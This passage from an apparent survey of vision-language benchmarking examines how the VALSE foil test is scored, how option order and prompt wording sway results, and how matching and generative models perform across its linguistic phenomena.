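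A low single-sentence accuracy may only mean that the threshold is in the wrong place. In the example, raising it to 0.63 would let the model judge five of the eight sentences correctly instead of four, though no threshold would do better. CLIP has no natural threshold, since its training only pushes the scores of true pairs above those of false ones, and Parcalabescu and colleagues report only pairwise accuracy for it.

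AUROC needs no threshold, but it requires scores to be comparable between images. The foil of item 1 scores 0.81, higher than the captions of the other three items, perhaps only because the first image shows its objects more clearly. If such differences between images are much larger than those between a caption and its foil, a model could rank every caption above its own foil and still have an AUROC only slightly above 50%. ViLBERT 12-in-1, a version of ViLBERT trained further on 12 tasks, shows a similar gap between pairwise accuracy (75.7%) and AUROC (59.8%) on VALSE's standard coreference items.

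The smaller of the caption and foil figures identifies models that accept or reject almost everything, but it does not separate this tendency from a lack of ability. LXMERT scored 41.6% on existence, below the 50% that Parcalabescu and colleagues give as the random baseline, even though it judged more than half of the sentences correctly. The smaller figure also does not show whether a model accepts too much or rejects too much, so it is best to read both the caption and foil figures.

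### Three ways to question a generative model

With generative models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL, the tester first has to decide what counts as an answer. One option is to use the probabilities that the model assigns to each next word. The tester supplies the image and adds up the log-probabilities of the words in each sentence:

log P(T | I) = Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, I)

The sentence T with the higher total is chosen. This method needs no question or answer letters, and it scores each sentence separately, as CLIP does. But the total also reflects how common the wording is, so an ordinary foil can score higher than an unusual caption whatever the image shows. Longer sentences also tend to get lower totals, since each additional word contributes another probability below one. Parcalabescu and colleagues used perplexity when comparing captions and foils using text-only language models. Perplexity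 reduces the effect of length by averaging over the words.

Another option is to show the model both sentences and ask it to choose. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, asked "Which caption is a correct description of the image?" and listed the two sentences as A and B. They randomised the order so the correct caption was A half the time, and reported the share of correct choices as pairwise accuracy.

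They also used a third format, which presents one sentence and asks whether it is correct (A) or incorrect (B). This gives caption accuracy, foil accuracy and single-sentence accuracy. Because A always means "correct", a model's preference for one letter would look like a tendency to accept or reject too many sentences. BakLLaVA, one of the four models they tested, rejected every sentence in this format, although it usually chose the caption when shown both caption and foil. Its answers could reflect a strict standard for captions or a habit of answering B. Swapping the two letters on half of the items would show which.

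### Why the two pairwise figures are not comparable

A matching model scores each sentence separately. A generative model choosing between A and B receives both sentences in one sequence, so its attention layers can connect them. In VALSE's cat and pocket knife example, the model can detect that the sentences differ only in "on" and "underneath", and use that difference to select which part of the scene to check. Because the question implies that one sentence is correct, the model can also answer by eliminating the wrong one.

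Giving a model the caption and foil together also makes it easier to reject an oddly worded foil without using the image, because the model can compare the two wordings directly. A matching model scores each sentence separately, so odd wording matters only through its effect on that sentence's score.

Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that the A/B format is more permissive for these reasons, but they still plot the generative models' results next to the pairwise accuracy of CLIP, LXMERT and the other older models. The chart doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the question format.

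A closer equivalent would be to ask the generative model about each sentence separately and use the strength of its answer, log P(yes) − log P(no), as a matching score. Zhang (2026) did this for ordinary multiple-choice questions about images in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*. With four Qwen models, asking about each option alone gave accuracies 1.4 to 4.2 points lower on most question-answering sets than showing all the options together and averaging over their order. The gap was 5.8 points on MMMU, which has questions from many academic subjects. The two methods were about equal on some other sets, such as one of pet photographs.

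The gap suggests that models do better when they see the alternatives, but the prompts were also worded differently. When Zhang listed the alternatives and still asked about one option at a time, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. These were not foil tests, so the size of the effect on VALSE could be quite different.

### The order of the options

Another problem with asking models to choose between A and B is that they often prefer a certain letter or position. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the items and answers "A" on the rest. If the caption comes first half of the time, the model gets half of the remaining 40% right and scores 80%. If the caption always comes first, it scores 100%. Randomising the order prevents the 100% score, but it does not reveal that a quarter of the correct answers behind the 80% score were luck.

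Asking each question in both orders does show it. If an item counts only when both answers are correct, the same model scores 60%. The score expected from guessing also changes. A model that flips a coin for each answer gets 25%, and one that always answers "A" gets zero.

Zhang measured how often such preferences change an answer. On CV-Bench, where each question has between two and six options, reversing the options changed 5% to 13% of the answers of the four Qwen models. On MMMU it changed 30% to 45%. Averaging over different orders reduced these changes. For two options, suppose that the model's score for an answer is the sum of a content term and a position term. The caption's lead over the foil in the two orders is then

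(c + a) − (f + b) and (c + b) − (f + a)

where c and f are the content terms and a and b are the terms for first and second place. The average of the two is c − f, so the position terms cancel out. In practice they cancel only approximately, because the effect of position is not simply additive, but for the smallest Qwen model on CV-Bench the share of changed answers fell from 12.7% to 1.9%.

The newest models in a larger audit were less sensitive to the order of the options, but they still changed some answers. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, gave 18 models the same questions with the options in six different orders and measured the share of questions on which at least one answer differed. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT 5.5, 11% for Gemini-Pro 3.1 and 13% for Claude Opus 4.7, compared with 79% for the smallest open model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B. These rates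 cover two text-only question sets and one with images, MathVision. In a separate experiment on MathVision alone, the rate for Gemini-Pro 3.1 was 29%. MathVision consists of hard mathematics problems, so the images may not be the cause of the higher rate.

Some answers would have changed even without a new order, since answers also varied when Paruchuri and colleagues sent identical questions to two Gemini models several times. On one of the text-only sets, the order seemed to account for about 51% to 75% of the changes. The rates of changed answers are also not comparable with Zhang's, because six orders allow more chances for a change than a single reversal.

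The most relevant finding for foil tests is that the preference becomes stronger when the options are alike. In *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025) asked models to choose among four descriptions of, say, a bird. The wrong descriptions came from unrelated categories in the easy version and from very similar species in the hard one. They also reversed the labels, so that the first option was D and the last was A, to distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. The choices were fairly balanced on easy questions. On hard ones, LLaVA-v1.5-13B chose "A" almost three times as often as it was correct, whether A was the first option or the last, while InternVL2.5-8B stayed much closer to the distribution of correct answers.

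A caption and its foil are usually even more alike than these descriptions. The choice can still be easy, since "no animals" and "animals" differ by one word but describe obviously different scenes. The preference probably matters most when the model cannot detect the difference, which is also when a lucky guess is most misleading.

### The wording of the question

Controlling the order still leaves many arbitrary choices in the prompt. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, varied only the labels (such as A or 1), the punctuation after them and the separator between options. They tested seven models on the resulting 48 formats, all with the same meaning, while also rotating the options. The ranking of the models often changed. In the most extreme case, LLaVA-OneVision moved from second-lowest to first place on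 one dataset, with a difference in accuracy of almost 50 points. Format mattered less for GPT-5.2-mini, a newer commercial model, which scored between 67.6% and 71.8% on a set of high-resolution images.

They traced part of the problem to the way models split text into units. Some models join a bracket and a letter into a single unit, such as "(A", so the letter A never appears by itself in the input. Accuracy was often lower in such formats. Parcalabescu and Frank's prompts for VALSE also put the letters in brackets, so this may cause errors there too.

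The wording of the prompt also affects scores. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, tried 61 types of prompt on ten models and found that accuracy could shift by up to 15%. Some of their prompts were deliberately unhelpful, such as one telling the model to act as a careless student, so reasonable wordings should produce a smaller range. But even the plainest prompt can favor some models over others. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-4o scored 53.5% with the plainest prompt, below its average of 57.8% across the prompts (leaving out the highest and lowest tenth), while the small InternVL2.5-1B scored 36.6%, above its average of 33.1%.

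A difference of a few points between two generative models on VALSE therefore means little if each model answered only one version of the question. Using several prompts, each with the two sentences in both orders, would give a more reliable result.

### What goes into the VALSE average

VALSE's results table ends with an average for each model, and Parcalabescu and Frank's chart compares models by this average alone. The average is the unweighted mean of 11 columns: the ten instruments and the sample of noun foils from *FOIL it!*. The noun foils are not one of VALSE's six phenomena, and they are much easier for most of the models. CLIP's pairwise accuracy on them is 88.8%, and without that column its average drops from 64.0% to 61.6%.

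The remaining columns also carry equal weight, whatever their size. The clean coreference instrument, with 104 items, counts as much as the actant swap with 949, so each of its items has about nine times as much influence. Counting contributes three columns and existence only one. Other reasonable ways of averaging the published scores give different results:

| Average pairwise accuracy (%) | CLIP | ViLBERT | LXMERT |
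|---|---|---|---|
| Published, 11 columns | 64.0 | 63.7 | 59.6 |
| Ten instruments, without nouns | 61.6 | 61.3 | 56.9 |
| Six phenomena, equal weight | 61.9 | 61.0 | 59.5 |
| All 6,759 items, equal weight | 62.4 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

CLIP scores higher than ViLBERT in the first three rows and lower in the last, but the differences are too small to show that either model is better. LXMERT's average depends more on the method. It does well on existence (78.6%) and poorly on actant swap (45.8%) and coreference, and the weights of these tests vary from row to row.

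Averages can also hide opposite errors, which partly cancel out. Across the 11 columns, LXMERT accepted 59.3% of the captions and rejected 47.6% of the foils on average, which looks like a slight tendency to accept. But it accepted far too much on standard coreference (81.2% of captions accepted, 18.4% of foils rejected) and rejected too much on action replacement (35.8% of captions accepted, 66.4% of foils rejected).

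## Results for matching models, and what training changed

Parcalabescu and colleagues tested five matching models, released between 2019 and 2021, on VALSE. Newer models have since outperformed most of them, but later studies still use their scores as a baseline.

| Pairwise accuracy (%) | CLIP | LXMERT | ViLBERT | ViLBERT 12-in-1 | VisualBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 66.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 95.6 | 39.7 |
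| Plurality | 56.2 | 64.4 | 61.2 | 72.4 | 45.7 |
| Counting, balanced | 62.1 | 62.2 | 58.6 | 76.7 | 48.2 |
| Counting, small numbers | 62.5 | 69.2 | 62.9 | 80.2 | 48.2 |
| Counting, adversarial | 57.5 | 42.6 | 73.7 | 77.3 | 50.0 |
| Spatial relations | 64.3 | 60.2 | 57.2 | 67.7 | 39.7 |
| Action replacement | 75.6 | 54.8 | 70.7 | 65.9 | 49.2 |
| Actant swap | 68.6 | 45.8 | 68.3 | 58.9 | 44.4 |
| Coreference, standard | 52.1 | 46.8 | 47.2 | 75.7 | 49.5 |
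| Coreference, clean | 49.7 | 44.2 | 48.1 | 69.2 | 47.6 |
| Noun foils (*FOIL it!*) | 88.8 | 87.1 | 86.9 | 86.9 | 48.5 |
| Average | 64.0 | 59.6 | 63.7 | 75.1 | 46.4 |

### The 2022 scores by phenomenon

The four models other than VisualBERT choose the caption over a noun foil 87% to 89% of the time, but average only 57% to 74% on VALSE's own ten instruments. They recognise objects much better than they handle the linguistic constructions that VALSE tests.

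Existence is the closest of the six phenomena to object recognition, and two models, 12-in-1 (95.6%) and LXMERT (78.6%), do fairly well on it. None of the five vision-language models reaches 70% on spatial relations, and text-only language models score higher than all five on both spatial relations and the actant swap.

The ranking changes on the action tests. CLIP and ViLBERT lead on both, while 12-in-1 drops to 58.9% on the actant swap and LXMERT to 45.8%. These scores are low even though many of the swapped sentences are absurd.

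CLIP, LXMERT and ViLBERT do no better than guessing on coreference. Their matching scores apparently do not reflect whether the final "yes" or "no" is correct for the image. Pronouns probably have little to do with this, since few of the published examples depend on them.

VisualBERT needs a separate explanation, because it fails even on nouns. On average it accepted 0.3% of the captions and rejected 97.3% of the foils, so it rejected nearly every sentence. Parcalabescu and colleagues point to its unusual matching training, in which the model receives an image with a correct caption and judges whether a second sentence also fits. The two sentences usually differ a great deal in training, and the researchers suggest that near-identical sentences might bias the model against predicting foils. But that bias would make the model accept too many sentences, and VisualBERT accepted very few. Its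 matching score seems to have been unusable in this format, in which case its results are weak evidence of what it had learned.

The other models were also unreliable on single sentences, despite their high pairwise accuracy. On existence, 12-in-1 accepted 85.0% of the captions and rejected 93.1% of the foils. On spatial relations, it accepted 93.5% of the captions but rejected only 13.3% of the foils.

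### LXMERT and small numbers

LXMERT scores 69.2% on the small-number counting items but only 42.6% on the adversarial ones, where the larger number is always correct.

Larger groups are harder to count, so some decline is expected. But a model that could not count at all, and had no preference among numbers, would score about 50%. With 691 items, random guessing would score between 46% and 54% in 95% of runs. LXMERT scored below that range, so it must have favoured the smaller number on many items it could not solve.

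Parcalabescu and colleagues designed the test to detect a bias toward common numbers. The score is consistent with such a bias but does not prove it, because a model that misses some objects in a crowded scene would also choose numbers that are too low.

ViLBERT's score instead rises from 62.9% on small numbers to 73.7% on the adversarial items. It gets only 58.6% on balanced counting, so it is unlikely to be good at counting large groups. It may prefer larger numbers, or it may benefit from items where a rough estimate is enough. Even text-only models do not all prefer frequent numbers, as GPT-1 chose the larger number in 69.5% of the adversarial items. 12-in-1's scores are the best evidence of counting from the image, because all three are between 76% and 81%.

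### What 12-in-1 had already seen

12-in-1's results are also the hardest to call zero-shot, because several of its training datasets are closely related to the sources of VALSE's items. In *12-in-1*, Lu, Goswami and colleagues (2019) started from ViLBERT's design and trained a single model on 12 datasets, with tasks that included answering questions, matching images with captions, finding the object that a phrase refers to and judging statements about images.

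| VALSE items | Source | Related training data for 12-in-1 | Change from ViLBERT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Visual7W, "how many" questions | Visual7W "which" questions, Visual Genome questions, VQA | +30.1 |
| Counting (three instruments) | Visual7W, "how many" questions | The same | +3.6 to +18.1 |
| Plurality | COCO captions | COCO captions | +11.2 |
| Spatial relations | COCO captions | COCO captions | +10.5 |
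| Coreference (two instruments) | VisDial, on COCO images | Yes/no dialogues about COCO images, from GuessWhat | +28.5 and +21.1 |
| Action replacement | SWiG | None | −4.8 |
| Actant swap | SWiG | None | −9.4 |
| Noun foils | COCO captions | COCO captions | 0.0 |

Lu and colleagues removed the test images of all 12 datasets from every training set, which cut the number of training images by 13% on average. This protects the tests of those 12 datasets but not VALSE, which did not exist yet and takes many items from training and validation sets. For VQA, the removal reduced the training images from 123,287, the size of COCO's training and validation sets combined, to 98,861, so about four fifths of the COCO images remained. If VALSE's COCO images are spread evenly over those sets, 12-in-1 had trained on most of them.

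12-in-1 may also have seen some of the questions. Visual7W grew out of the Visual Genome project, and 12-in-1 trained on almost 1.3 million question-answer pairs from Visual Genome. Some of the "how many" questions that VALSE turned into statements could be among them. The published counts are totals for each dataset, so they don't show how many VALSE items are affected.

The model improved on every phenomenon with a related training source and got worse on both action instruments, which have none. Familiar images cannot fully explain the gains, because the noun foils also use COCO images and the score on them did not change. More likely, the 12 tasks taught skills that VALSE tests: answering questions about number and presence, and reading dialogues that contain "yes" and "no". Question answering alone is not enough, because LXMERT also trained on it and fails at coreference. The comparison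 with ViLBERT does not fully isolate the effect of the 12 tasks, though, because Lu and colleagues also improved the pretraining.

12-in-1 is therefore zero-shot only in that it never trained to choose between captions and foils; the data were not new to it. Its 95.6% on existence is good evidence that a model of this design can learn the distinction, but weak evidence that it would do so from ordinary image captions. ViLBERT, which trained only on such captions, scores 65.5%. The same reservation applies in part to LXMERT and VisualBERT, which trained on COCO. Parcalabescu and colleagues ask anyone who reports VALSE results to list all earlier training data, which is sensible given this overlap.

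### Object positions against more data

Bugliarello and colleagues made a closer comparison in 2023, using models that share most of their design with ALBEF.

X-VLM is ALBEF with extra training on parts of images. The extra data are boxes drawn around regions, each with a label such as "dog" or a phrase such as "a cute brown dog". The model repeats ALBEF's usual training tasks while attending only to the part of the image inside the box, and it also learns to predict the box's coordinates from the whole image and the phrase.

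PEVL starts from a trained ALBEF and puts the positions into the text instead. A caption becomes, for example, "A cat < 10 73 206 175 > is napping", where the numbers are the corner coordinates of the box around the cat. The training procedure hides some of the words and numbers, and the model fills them in.

BLIP learns to generate captions and does not use positions. Its developers used it to write new captions for web images and to discard captions that did not fit. The version in the table below trained on 129 million images.

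| Pairwise accuracy (%) | ALBEF, 4M | X-VLM, 4M | ALBEF, 14M | PEVL, 14M | BLIP, 129M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 71.3 | 80.0 | 69.5 | 89.7 | 78.2 |
| Plurality | 78.8 | 77.8 | 76.0 | 65.5 | 75.9 |
| Counting, balanced | 62.2 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 66.0 | 63.4 |
| Counting, adversarial | 59.8 | 72.5 | 64.5 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| Spatial relations | 73.1 | 74.8 | 70.7 | 67.9 | 66.2 |
| Action replacement | 73.6 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 73.5 | 75.2 |
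| Actant swap | 58.4 | 65.0 | 60.5 | 59.4 | 59.0 |
| Coreference, standard | 52.4 | 50.1 | 55.9 | 58.2 | 56.4 |
| Noun foils | 95.5 | 92.5 | 96.1 | 90.9 | 93.2 |
| Published average | 69.1 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Average with equal weight per column | 67.8 | 70.5 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 67.5 |

(Both averages also include small-number counting and clean coreference.)

The last row is included because the published averages are not comparable with those from 2022. Recalculating them from the scores shows that Bugliarello and colleagues weighted every item equally for the models they tested, but copied the averages for CLIP, LXMERT and 12-in-1 from the VALSE paper, which weights every column equally. They report that the largest X-VLM, at 74.5%, closes the gap with 12-in-1, at 75.1%. If both averages weight the columns equally, X-VLM scores 72.6% and the gap is 2.5 points. This does not affect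 the comparisons among ALBEF, X-VLM, PEVL and BLIP.

Trained on the same 4 million images as ALBEF, X-VLM has a published average 3.3 points higher, which also exceeds that of the BLIP model trained on 129 million images. ALBEF gained only 0.3 points from more data of the same kind, when its training set grew from 4 to 14 million images. BLIP gained 1.0 point between 14 and 129 million, and a version with a larger image encoder averaged 70.3%. On existence, BLIP's score fell from 82.4% to 78.2% as the data grew, and to 73.3% with the larger encoder. Bugliarello and colleagues suspect that web captions, which often describe the image loosely, weaken distinctions that a model has learned from cleaner data.

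BLIP-2, a later model with a different design, scored 74.0% after training on the same 129 million images as BLIP. This also suggests that the amount of training data was not what limited BLIP's score, although BLIP-2 is larger than the basic BLIP.

On SVO-Probes, where the model must choose between two images for one sentence, every version of BLIP in the study scored close to 50%. In a standard retrieval test, the same models picked the right image for a caption out of the full set almost 80% of the time. A model that can do this should easily choose between two images, so the SVO-Probes scores were probably obtained incorrectly. BLIP's VALSE scores look sound, with more than 92% on noun foils.

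### Which part of the extra training helped

X-VLM outperforms ALBEF by wide margins on existence (8.7 points), balanced counting (6.8) and adversarial counting (12.7). On spatial relations it leads by only 1.7 points, too little to mean much with 535 items, although learning where objects are should help there. Perhaps matching phrases with small regions helps a model detect individual objects, which it needs to do to count them or recognize that something is absent.

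The released models also differ in their image encoders. To remove this difference, Bugliarello and colleagues retrained ALBEF and several variants of X-VLM from the same starting point. ALBEF scored 68.7% on VALSE. The best X-VLM variant, which used object labels and region descriptions from Visual Genome, scored 71.1%. Of the single sources, region descriptions helped most, with a score of 70.3%, compared with 68.6% for Visual Genome's object labels and 69.1% for COCO's. A region description like "a cute brown dog" contains more than a noun, so it is closer to what VALSE tests.

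They then kept all three sources of region data and varied the training tasks:

| Training tasks | VALSE average (%) |
|---|---|
| ALBEF, without region data | 68.7 |
| Region data added as ordinary image-text pairs | 69.3 |
| Matching text with the region inside the box | 69.1 |
| Predicting the box | 67.9 |

None of the three additions helps much on VALSE by itself, and box prediction alone scores slightly below ALBEF. The gain seems to need both tasks together, with the right descriptions, so it can't be attributed to predicting object positions alone. This is uncertain because the researchers trained each variant only once, and differences of a point may be chance.

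PEVL's average was unchanged, but some of its individual scores changed considerably. Compared with the ALBEF model it started from, it gained 20.2 points on existence but lost 10.5 on plurality and 2.8 on spatial relations. A version trained further on detecting relations between objects did even worse on spatial relations, scoring 64.5%, and its overall average also fell to 64.5%. Bugliarello and colleagues think that writing positions into the caption affects how the model represents the object's name less than a separate prediction task does. That could explain the lack of gains, but not the large improvement on existence.

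### Scores during training

All of these figures come from finished models, but results can depend on when training stops. Bugliarello and colleagues tracked their retrained models over 200,000 training steps. Scores on spatial relations rose gradually throughout. Counting scores rose briefly at first and then fell, while coreference scores never stabilized. Meanwhile, the models got steadily better at finding the right COCO image for a caption.

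This fits the hypothesis that retrieval does not require many of the distinctions in VALSE. If counting were necessary for matching captions with images, counting accuracy should not decline while matching improves. The finding also makes small differences between models harder to trust, because a model trained for less time could score higher on counting and lower on spatial relations than an otherwise identical one.

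The mixed correlations between VALSE's instruments and similar tests come from the same training runs. Correlations over the course of training, whether high or low, are weak evidence of whether two tests measure the same ability. Two scores that both rise as a model improves will correlate even if they measure different abilities, while noise can hide a real connection. Even VSR's development and test sets, whose overall scores had a correlation of 0.77, had negative correlations for "near", "ahead of" and "adjacent to".

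### Training on hard negative captions

If random mismatches don't teach models these distinctions, training on minimally wrong captions should help. Dönmez, Tilli and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *HNC* (2026). The paper was posted online in 2026, but the experiments are probably from around 2023, the year of the newest works it cites.

The training captions came from scene graphs, which list the objects in an image with their attributes and relations. A template turns an entry into a true sentence, such as "There are two jars", and changing one piece of information produces a false one. Where possible, the replacement comes from the same scene, so that the model cannot reject the sentence just because it mentions something absent. The 12 templates cover attributes, relations, counting, existence and logical combinations such as "either … or". They produced 16.4 million training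 captions for about 75,000 images.

Five older models with the same pretraining data were then trained on these captions, as was BLIP. Dönmez and colleagues measured single-sentence accuracy on VALSE and on their own test, for which people wrote captions of the same 12 types.

| Single-sentence accuracy (%) | VALSE, before | VALSE, after | HNC test, before | HNC test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
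| ViLBERT | 48.8 | 53.0 | 48.3 | 66.4 |
| LXMERT | 48.9 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 66.2 |
| UNITER | 48.4 | 53.9 | 47.7 | 67.1 |
| VisualBERT | 48.4 | 54.4 | 48.3 | 67.9 |
| VL-BERT | 48.5 | 53.5 | 48.1 | 67.3 |
| BLIP | 57.2 | 57.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |

The models gained 15 to 20 points on sentences like those they were trained on and 4 to 6 points on VALSE. BLIP gained nothing on VALSE overall, because its drop from 72.1% to 59.2% on noun foils cancelled out its gains on existence and counting.

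The gains on VALSE are mostly on phenomena that the training templates cover. VisualBERT, the weakest model in 2022, rose from 46.9% to 63.1% on existence and from 49.6% to 58.8% on small numbers. Coreference, which no template covers, stayed at 50%. Spatial relations are an exception. The training captions contain many of them, but VisualBERT rose only from 49.8% to 51.4%. The most common relations in the scene graphs are "to the left of" and "to the right of", whereas VALSE's items more often test prepositions such as "on" and "underneath". Learning one pair of prepositions may not help a model with another.

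Training on *FOIL it!* had the same narrow effect. It raised ViLBERT's accuracy on noun foils from 46.0% to 77.0%, but the model averaged only 50.9% on the rest of VALSE. ViLBERT reached 51.6% on VALSE after training on an equally small sample of HNC captions and 53.0% after training on the full set, which is about 83 times as large, so adding more captions from the same templates evidently helps little.

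Single-sentence accuracy may understate what the models learned, because it depends on a fixed threshold. In the 2022 tests, ViLBERT scored 51.3% on single-sentence accuracy and 63.7% on pairwise accuracy. Dönmez and colleagues do not report pairwise accuracy, so their models may have become better at ranking captions above foils than these figures indicate. The measure could also exaggerate the gain. Before the extra training, the models rejected many true captions, and some of the improvement may come from accepting more sentences. Some may also come from wording, since a text-only model trained on the same captions could tell true from false about 58% of the time.

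Behjati and Henderson (2025), in *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions*, changed the text encoder rather than the captions. Their model sorts the words of a caption into four groups and gives each group a vector, instead of compressing the sentence directly into a single vector. They did not test it on VALSE. On noun foils it scored 81.7%, against 80.9% for an ordinary encoder trained on the same data, and on the verb part of SVO-Probes it scored 70.1%, against 69.5%. An existing model with about ten times as much training data and a larger text encoder scored 82.5% on the nouns and 77.3% on the verbs. More data and a larger encoder thus made little difference to nouns but a considerable one to verbs, so the small effect of scale on VALSE averages may not hold for every construction.

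## Results for generative models

In their 2024 study, Parcalabescu and Frank ran four generative models, each with 7 billion parameters, on every VALSE item: BakLLaVA (October 2023), LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna (both January 2024), and mPLUG-Owl3 (August 2024). The two LLaVA-NeXT models are the same model built on different language models. They added mPLUG-Owl3, which was also trained on long videos, in a later version of the paper. The table gives the share of items on which each model chose the caption over the foil when it saw both.

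| Pairwise accuracy (%) | BakLLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | mPLUG-Owl3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 92 | 96 | 88 | 96 |
| Plurality | 78 | 81 | 71 | 87 |
| Counting, balanced | 77 | 78 | 73 | 86 |
| Counting, small numbers | 80 | 82 | 76 | 88 |
| Counting, adversarial | 73 | 67 | 59 | 89 |
| Spatial relations | 84 | 79 | 73 | 84 |
| Action replacement | 89 | 89 | 86 | 87 |
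| Actant swap | 82 | 90 | 88 | 83 |
| Coreference, standard | 78 | 84 | 83 | 88 |
| Coreference, clean | 78 | 84 | 78 | 77 |
| Noun foils (*FOIL it!*) | 98 | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| Average | 83 | 85 | 79 | 88 |

All four averages are higher than the 75.1% of 12-in-1, the best of the 2022 matching models, although 12-in-1 had to score each sentence separately. The best scores on existence are no higher than 12-in-1's. The largest gains are on spatial relations and coreference, where most of the 2022 models did poorly.

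The three older models score lowest on adversarial counting. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute this to a bias toward small numbers, but they describe the test backwards, with small numbers in the captions and large ones in the foils. In VALSE, the foils have the small numbers, which is still consistent with their explanation. An unbiased model should find these items easier than the balanced ones, since a rough estimate is often enough, yet the three models score 4 to 14 points lower on them. mPLUG-Owl3 scores 3 points higher.

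### One sentence at a time

When the models had to label a single sentence correct or incorrect, their averages fell to 50% for BakLLaVA, 56% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, 59% for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna and 76% for mPLUG-Owl3.

BakLLaVA scored 50% because it rejected every sentence, so the score doesn't measure how well it understands the images. When it had to choose between a caption and a foil, it chose correctly 83% of the time. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral has a milder form of the same problem. It accepted 17% of the captions and rejected 94% of the foils. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that both models use the language model Mistral-7B. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna, which differs from LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral only in its language model, accepted 71% of the captions and rejected 47% of the foils. How readily a model accepts a sentence therefore seems to depend heavily on its language model.

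How often a model accepts a caption also depends on the topic. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna accepted 99% of the correct captions about spatial relations and 96% of the foils, but only 10% of the correct captions in adversarial counting. Making the model stricter would improve its results on spatial relations but worsen them on counting.

mPLUG-Owl3 is more balanced overall, but it has similar weaknesses on particular instruments. In the table below, the last column is a range because the published figures do not reveal how often the two kinds of error fall on the same item. If a model judges *a*% of the captions and *b*% of the foils correctly, it judges both sentences correctly on at least *a* + *b* − 100% of the items, and at most on the smaller of *a* and *b*.

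| mPLUG-Owl3 (%) | Captions accepted | Foils rejected | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 91 | 98 | 89–91 |
| Plurality | 90 | 55 | 45–55 |
| Counting, balanced | 55 | 90 | 45–55 |
| Counting, small numbers | 74 | 87 | 61–74 |
| Counting, adversarial | 35 | 96 | 31–35 |
| Spatial relations | 93 | 25 | 18–25 |
| Action replacement | 74 | 72 | 46–72 |
| Actant swap | 73 | 60 | 33–60 |
| Coreference, standard | 88 | 82 | 70–82 |
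| Coreference, clean | 82 | 75 | 57–75 |
| Noun foils | 93 | 77 | 70–77 |

Spatial relations are the worst case. On at least 68% of the items, mPLUG-Owl3 called both the caption and the foil true, even though they contradict each other, as "on the table" and "under the table" do. 12-in-1 did much the same in 2022. In adversarial counting, mPLUG-Owl3 makes the opposite error. It rejected nearly all the foils, so it can usually tell that a group has more than three members, but it also rejected 65% of the correct numbers. It seems to estimate the number of objects without counting them exactly.

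Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that generative models do not generally outperform older ones on single-sentence accuracy. This is fair for three of the four generative models, since the older LXMERT and ViLBERT averaged about 53% and 51%, but mPLUG-Owl3 is clearly better than both.

### What the gap between the formats means

They also take the gap between the two formats as a sign that the models rely on linguistic priors, meaning expectations about which sentences are likely regardless of the image. This fits the finding that text accounts for a high share of the input's contribution in the same four models, but the gap alone is weak evidence of such reliance. BakLLaVA has the largest gap, 33 points, and its tendency to answer "incorrect" is enough to produce the lower of its two scores.

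mPLUG-Owl3's results are more useful here because it has no such habit. Its two scores are nearly equal on existence (96% and 95%) and on coreference (88% and 85% on the standard items, 77% and 78% on the clean ones). They are far apart on spatial relations (84% and 59%) and adversarial counting (89% and 65%). One possible reason is that an existence or coreference sentence already implies its alternative: there are animals or there are none, and the answer is yes or no. Seeing the other sentence adds little. A sentence about a spatial relation could be wrong in many ways, so the second sentence helps more. Odd wording probably contributes as well, since many of the relations foils are odd and the coreference foils are not.

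### Adding solved examples to the prompt

*Evaluating Linguistic Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs in the Lens of Few-Shot Learning* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on VALSE one sentence at a time, asking "Does the following sentence describe the image?" Without examples, the highest averages over the six phenomena and the noun foils were 77.4% for InternVL-Chat-V1.5 (26 billion parameters) and 76.7% for a LLaVA-NeXT model (34 billion). That LLaVA-NeXT model scored far above the two smaller ones, although the yes-or-no wording may have helped as much as its size. No model exceeded 61.3% on spatial relations, so mPLUG-Owl3's weakness there is common.

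Some averages were far below the 50% that guessing would give. OpenFlamingo-3B scored 17.2% because many of its replies were neither yes nor no. Four solved examples, chosen at random, taught it the answer format and raised its score to 51.7%, which is barely better than guessing.

Examples similar to the test item helped more. The researchers used CLIP to find the 100 items whose images were most similar to the test image, then chose the four or eight with the most similar sentences. They also added a written explanation to each example so that the model would reason before answering. Simply asking for reasoning had not worked, because the models often answered without giving any. The researchers generated the explanations with LLaVA-NeXT-34B and discarded those that reached the wrong answer.

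The explanations' effect varied widely. Idefics-9B rose from 60.4% with four similar examples to 77.2% with ones that included explanations, and to 80.6% with eight. MMICL fell from 61.7% to 28.4% because it produced reasoning but no final answer. On existence, the easiest phenomenon, explanations usually lowered scores, and Idefics2-8B dropped from 94.3% to 79.8%. Dogan and colleagues found that the models invented details or reasoned about something irrelevant.

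The most surprising result is that Idefics-9B scored 83.6% on spatial relations when given eight examples with explanations, 22 points above the best model without examples. The set-up may be flawed, because the examples came from VALSE itself and the paper mentions excluding only the image-sentence pair under test. Each VALSE image appears with a second, almost identical sentence that has the opposite answer. If that second pair remained available, it would be the most similar example in both image and text, and a model could answer correctly by reversing its label. The examples printed in the paper show other images, so the researchers may have excluded these pairs without saying so. Until that is clear, the gains on relations are doubtful evidence of better grounding.

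### FewMMBench

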